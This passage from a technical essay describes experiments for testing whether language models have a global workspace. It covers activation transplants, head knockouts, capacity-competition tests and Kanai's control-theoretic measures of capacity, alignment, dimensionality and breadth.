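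As controls, the experimenter should apply random changes of the same size and swap an unrelated property of Ana, such as her age. A low success rate would not rule out that the model uses the content, because the model could still take the answer from the word "Lisbon". In the dual-route models, a transplant moved only 15% and 26% of answers, but random changes moved less than 1%.

#### One format or several

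To test for a shared format, the experimenter learns a separate country direction from each of the four questions and applies each direction to all four, giving 16 combinations. If the format is shared, hybrid answers should appear in all 16. If the links are separate, they should appear mainly in the four combinations where a direction is applied to the question it was learned from.

Joint knockouts then test whether the same heads carry the country information for every question. For each question, the experimenter finds the heads that carry this information directly and those that relay it through other positions. Removing each set alone and then both together shows whether one set can compensate for the loss of the other. Applying one question's joint knockout to the other three questions shows whether they depend on the same heads. Repeating the knockouts on sentences that don't involve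 a country, with equally demanding questions, would show whether removing the heads damages the model more generally.

#### Competition between two contents

Adding "Ben grew up in Oslo" would be a weak test of capacity, because the two countries would be at different positions and attention could retrieve whichever one the question required. The test must require one position to use both countries at once, for example to add Ana's and Ben's fees.

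The experimenter strengthens Ben's country at that position in small steps and measures how strongly the answer still depends on Ana's. The experimenter then does the same for questions that combine their guides, badges or places in the queue. If the two countries compete for one limited space, Ana's country should stop influencing the answers to all these questions at about the same strength of Ben's country. If the links are separate, it might lose influence at different strengths, or not at all. An abrupt loss would also be evidence of ignition. A control would strengthen an irrelevant concept by the same amount, because any large enough vector can shrink the contributions of others when the model normalises the residual stream.

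Dehaene and Naccache propose similar tests, with stimuli of graded strength and with two concepts held in mind at once. They also note that the J-space's roughly 25 active vectors seem to represent about six coherent ideas in total, typically one or two per layer, so two concepts may be too few to reach the limit. The experiment should therefore continue with four, eight and more people, and compare each result with the result for a text that has as many people but a question about only one.

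### Workspace conditions beyond information flow

Even clear success in all these tests would leave parts of the theory untested. The experimenter chooses what counts as a reader, so the tests cannot show that the readers are specialised modules working in parallel. For example, the lookup and the sum might rely on largely the same circuits. No list of questions can cover every process in the model either, so a claim that content is available to every process would always go beyond the evidence.

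Showing that content reaches many readers also doesn't explain how the model selected it. He and Wu trained versions of AFGW with fixed, equal weights in place of the competition for the workspace. When they transplanted all of the source's messages, these models gave the hybrid answer in 2,001 of 2,048 cases, the same number as the main models. A network can therefore pass the transplant test without any selection. For Claude, Butlin and co-authors point out that no mechanistic account yet explains how information enters the proposed workspace. One could change what the J-space holds and record what enters next, but this would test control over entry rather than which readers receive the content.

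Global availability is only one of Dehaene and Naccache's two criteria for a conscious machine. The other is self-monitoring, meaning that the system gathers information about itself and uses it in its reasoning. A model could make the country available to every process and still have no information about its own errors or confidence.

### A control-theoretic version

Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, offers a way to search a whole network for a workspace without deciding in advance which content to test. The method takes a set of units and asks whether activity elsewhere can drive it, and whether it can affect activity elsewhere in return. For a linear network, the equations are

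z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t and y_t = C z_t

Here z is the state of the candidate set, u the activity in the rest of the network, and y the effect that the set sends back. An input that spends n further steps inside the set before leaving has the effect C AⁿB. Kanai collects these effects in one large matrix, whose singular values η_i give the strengths of the independent patterns that can enter the set and leave it again. Four quantities summarise the result:

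- Capacity is the greatest total strength possible, given how strongly the set can receive and send.
- Alignment is the share of this capacity that the set achieves. It is low if the patterns that get in differ from those that can get out.
- Effective dimensionality is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is each pattern's share of the total strength. It is 1 if a single pattern dominates and 4 if four are equally strong.
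- Breadth measures how evenly the effects are spread over all pairs of sending and receiving modules, with a maximum of 1.

Kanai tested these measures on a simulated network of 64 units with a four-unit workspace and several decoys:

| Set of four units | Capacity | Alignment | Effective dimensionality | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 3.70 | 0.98 | 3.84 | 0.93 |
| Densely connected hub | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
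| Two receivers and two broadcasters | 2.78 | 0.15 | 2.96 | 0.83 |
| Broadcasters only | 0.15 | 0.90 | 3.40 | 0.70 |

The hub has many connections but transmits essentially one pattern. The set with two receivers and two broadcasters can receive and send, but what it receives has little influence on what it sends, so it achieves only 0.40 of its capacity of 2.78. In a transformer, a start token would fail even more clearly, because no other token can affect it.

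The four quantities can also move in opposite directions. Kanai analysed electrical recordings from the brains of four macaques, awake and under deep anaesthesia. For sets of four recording sites, anaesthesia raised capacity to 2.36 times its waking value and total strength to 2.13 times, but lowered alignment to 0.91 times. Judged by strength alone, the workspace would seem more active under anaesthesia. Kanai presents this as a trial of the method rather than a test of the theory, but it is a good reason not to treat the amount of flow as a measure of availability.

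The method covers only some of the conditions in the hypothesis table. Alignment and breadth correspond to one message with many senders and readers. But the calculation does not show how the readers use the content, so a set that relays finished answers could score as well as one that supports recombination. The experimenter must also divide the network into modules before measuring breadth. Kanai acknowledges that the model does not explain how contents compete, why access is serial or how one content suppresses another.

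An experimenter could apply the method to a language model by treating layers as time steps and using Jacobians in place of A, B and C. But like other gradient methods, this would make a set whose effect had levelled off, as in the toy network, appear to send nothing. Kanai makes a similar point about routes that open only when a change is large enough, and proposes also measuring responses to changes of realistic size. In a language model, that would mean patching.
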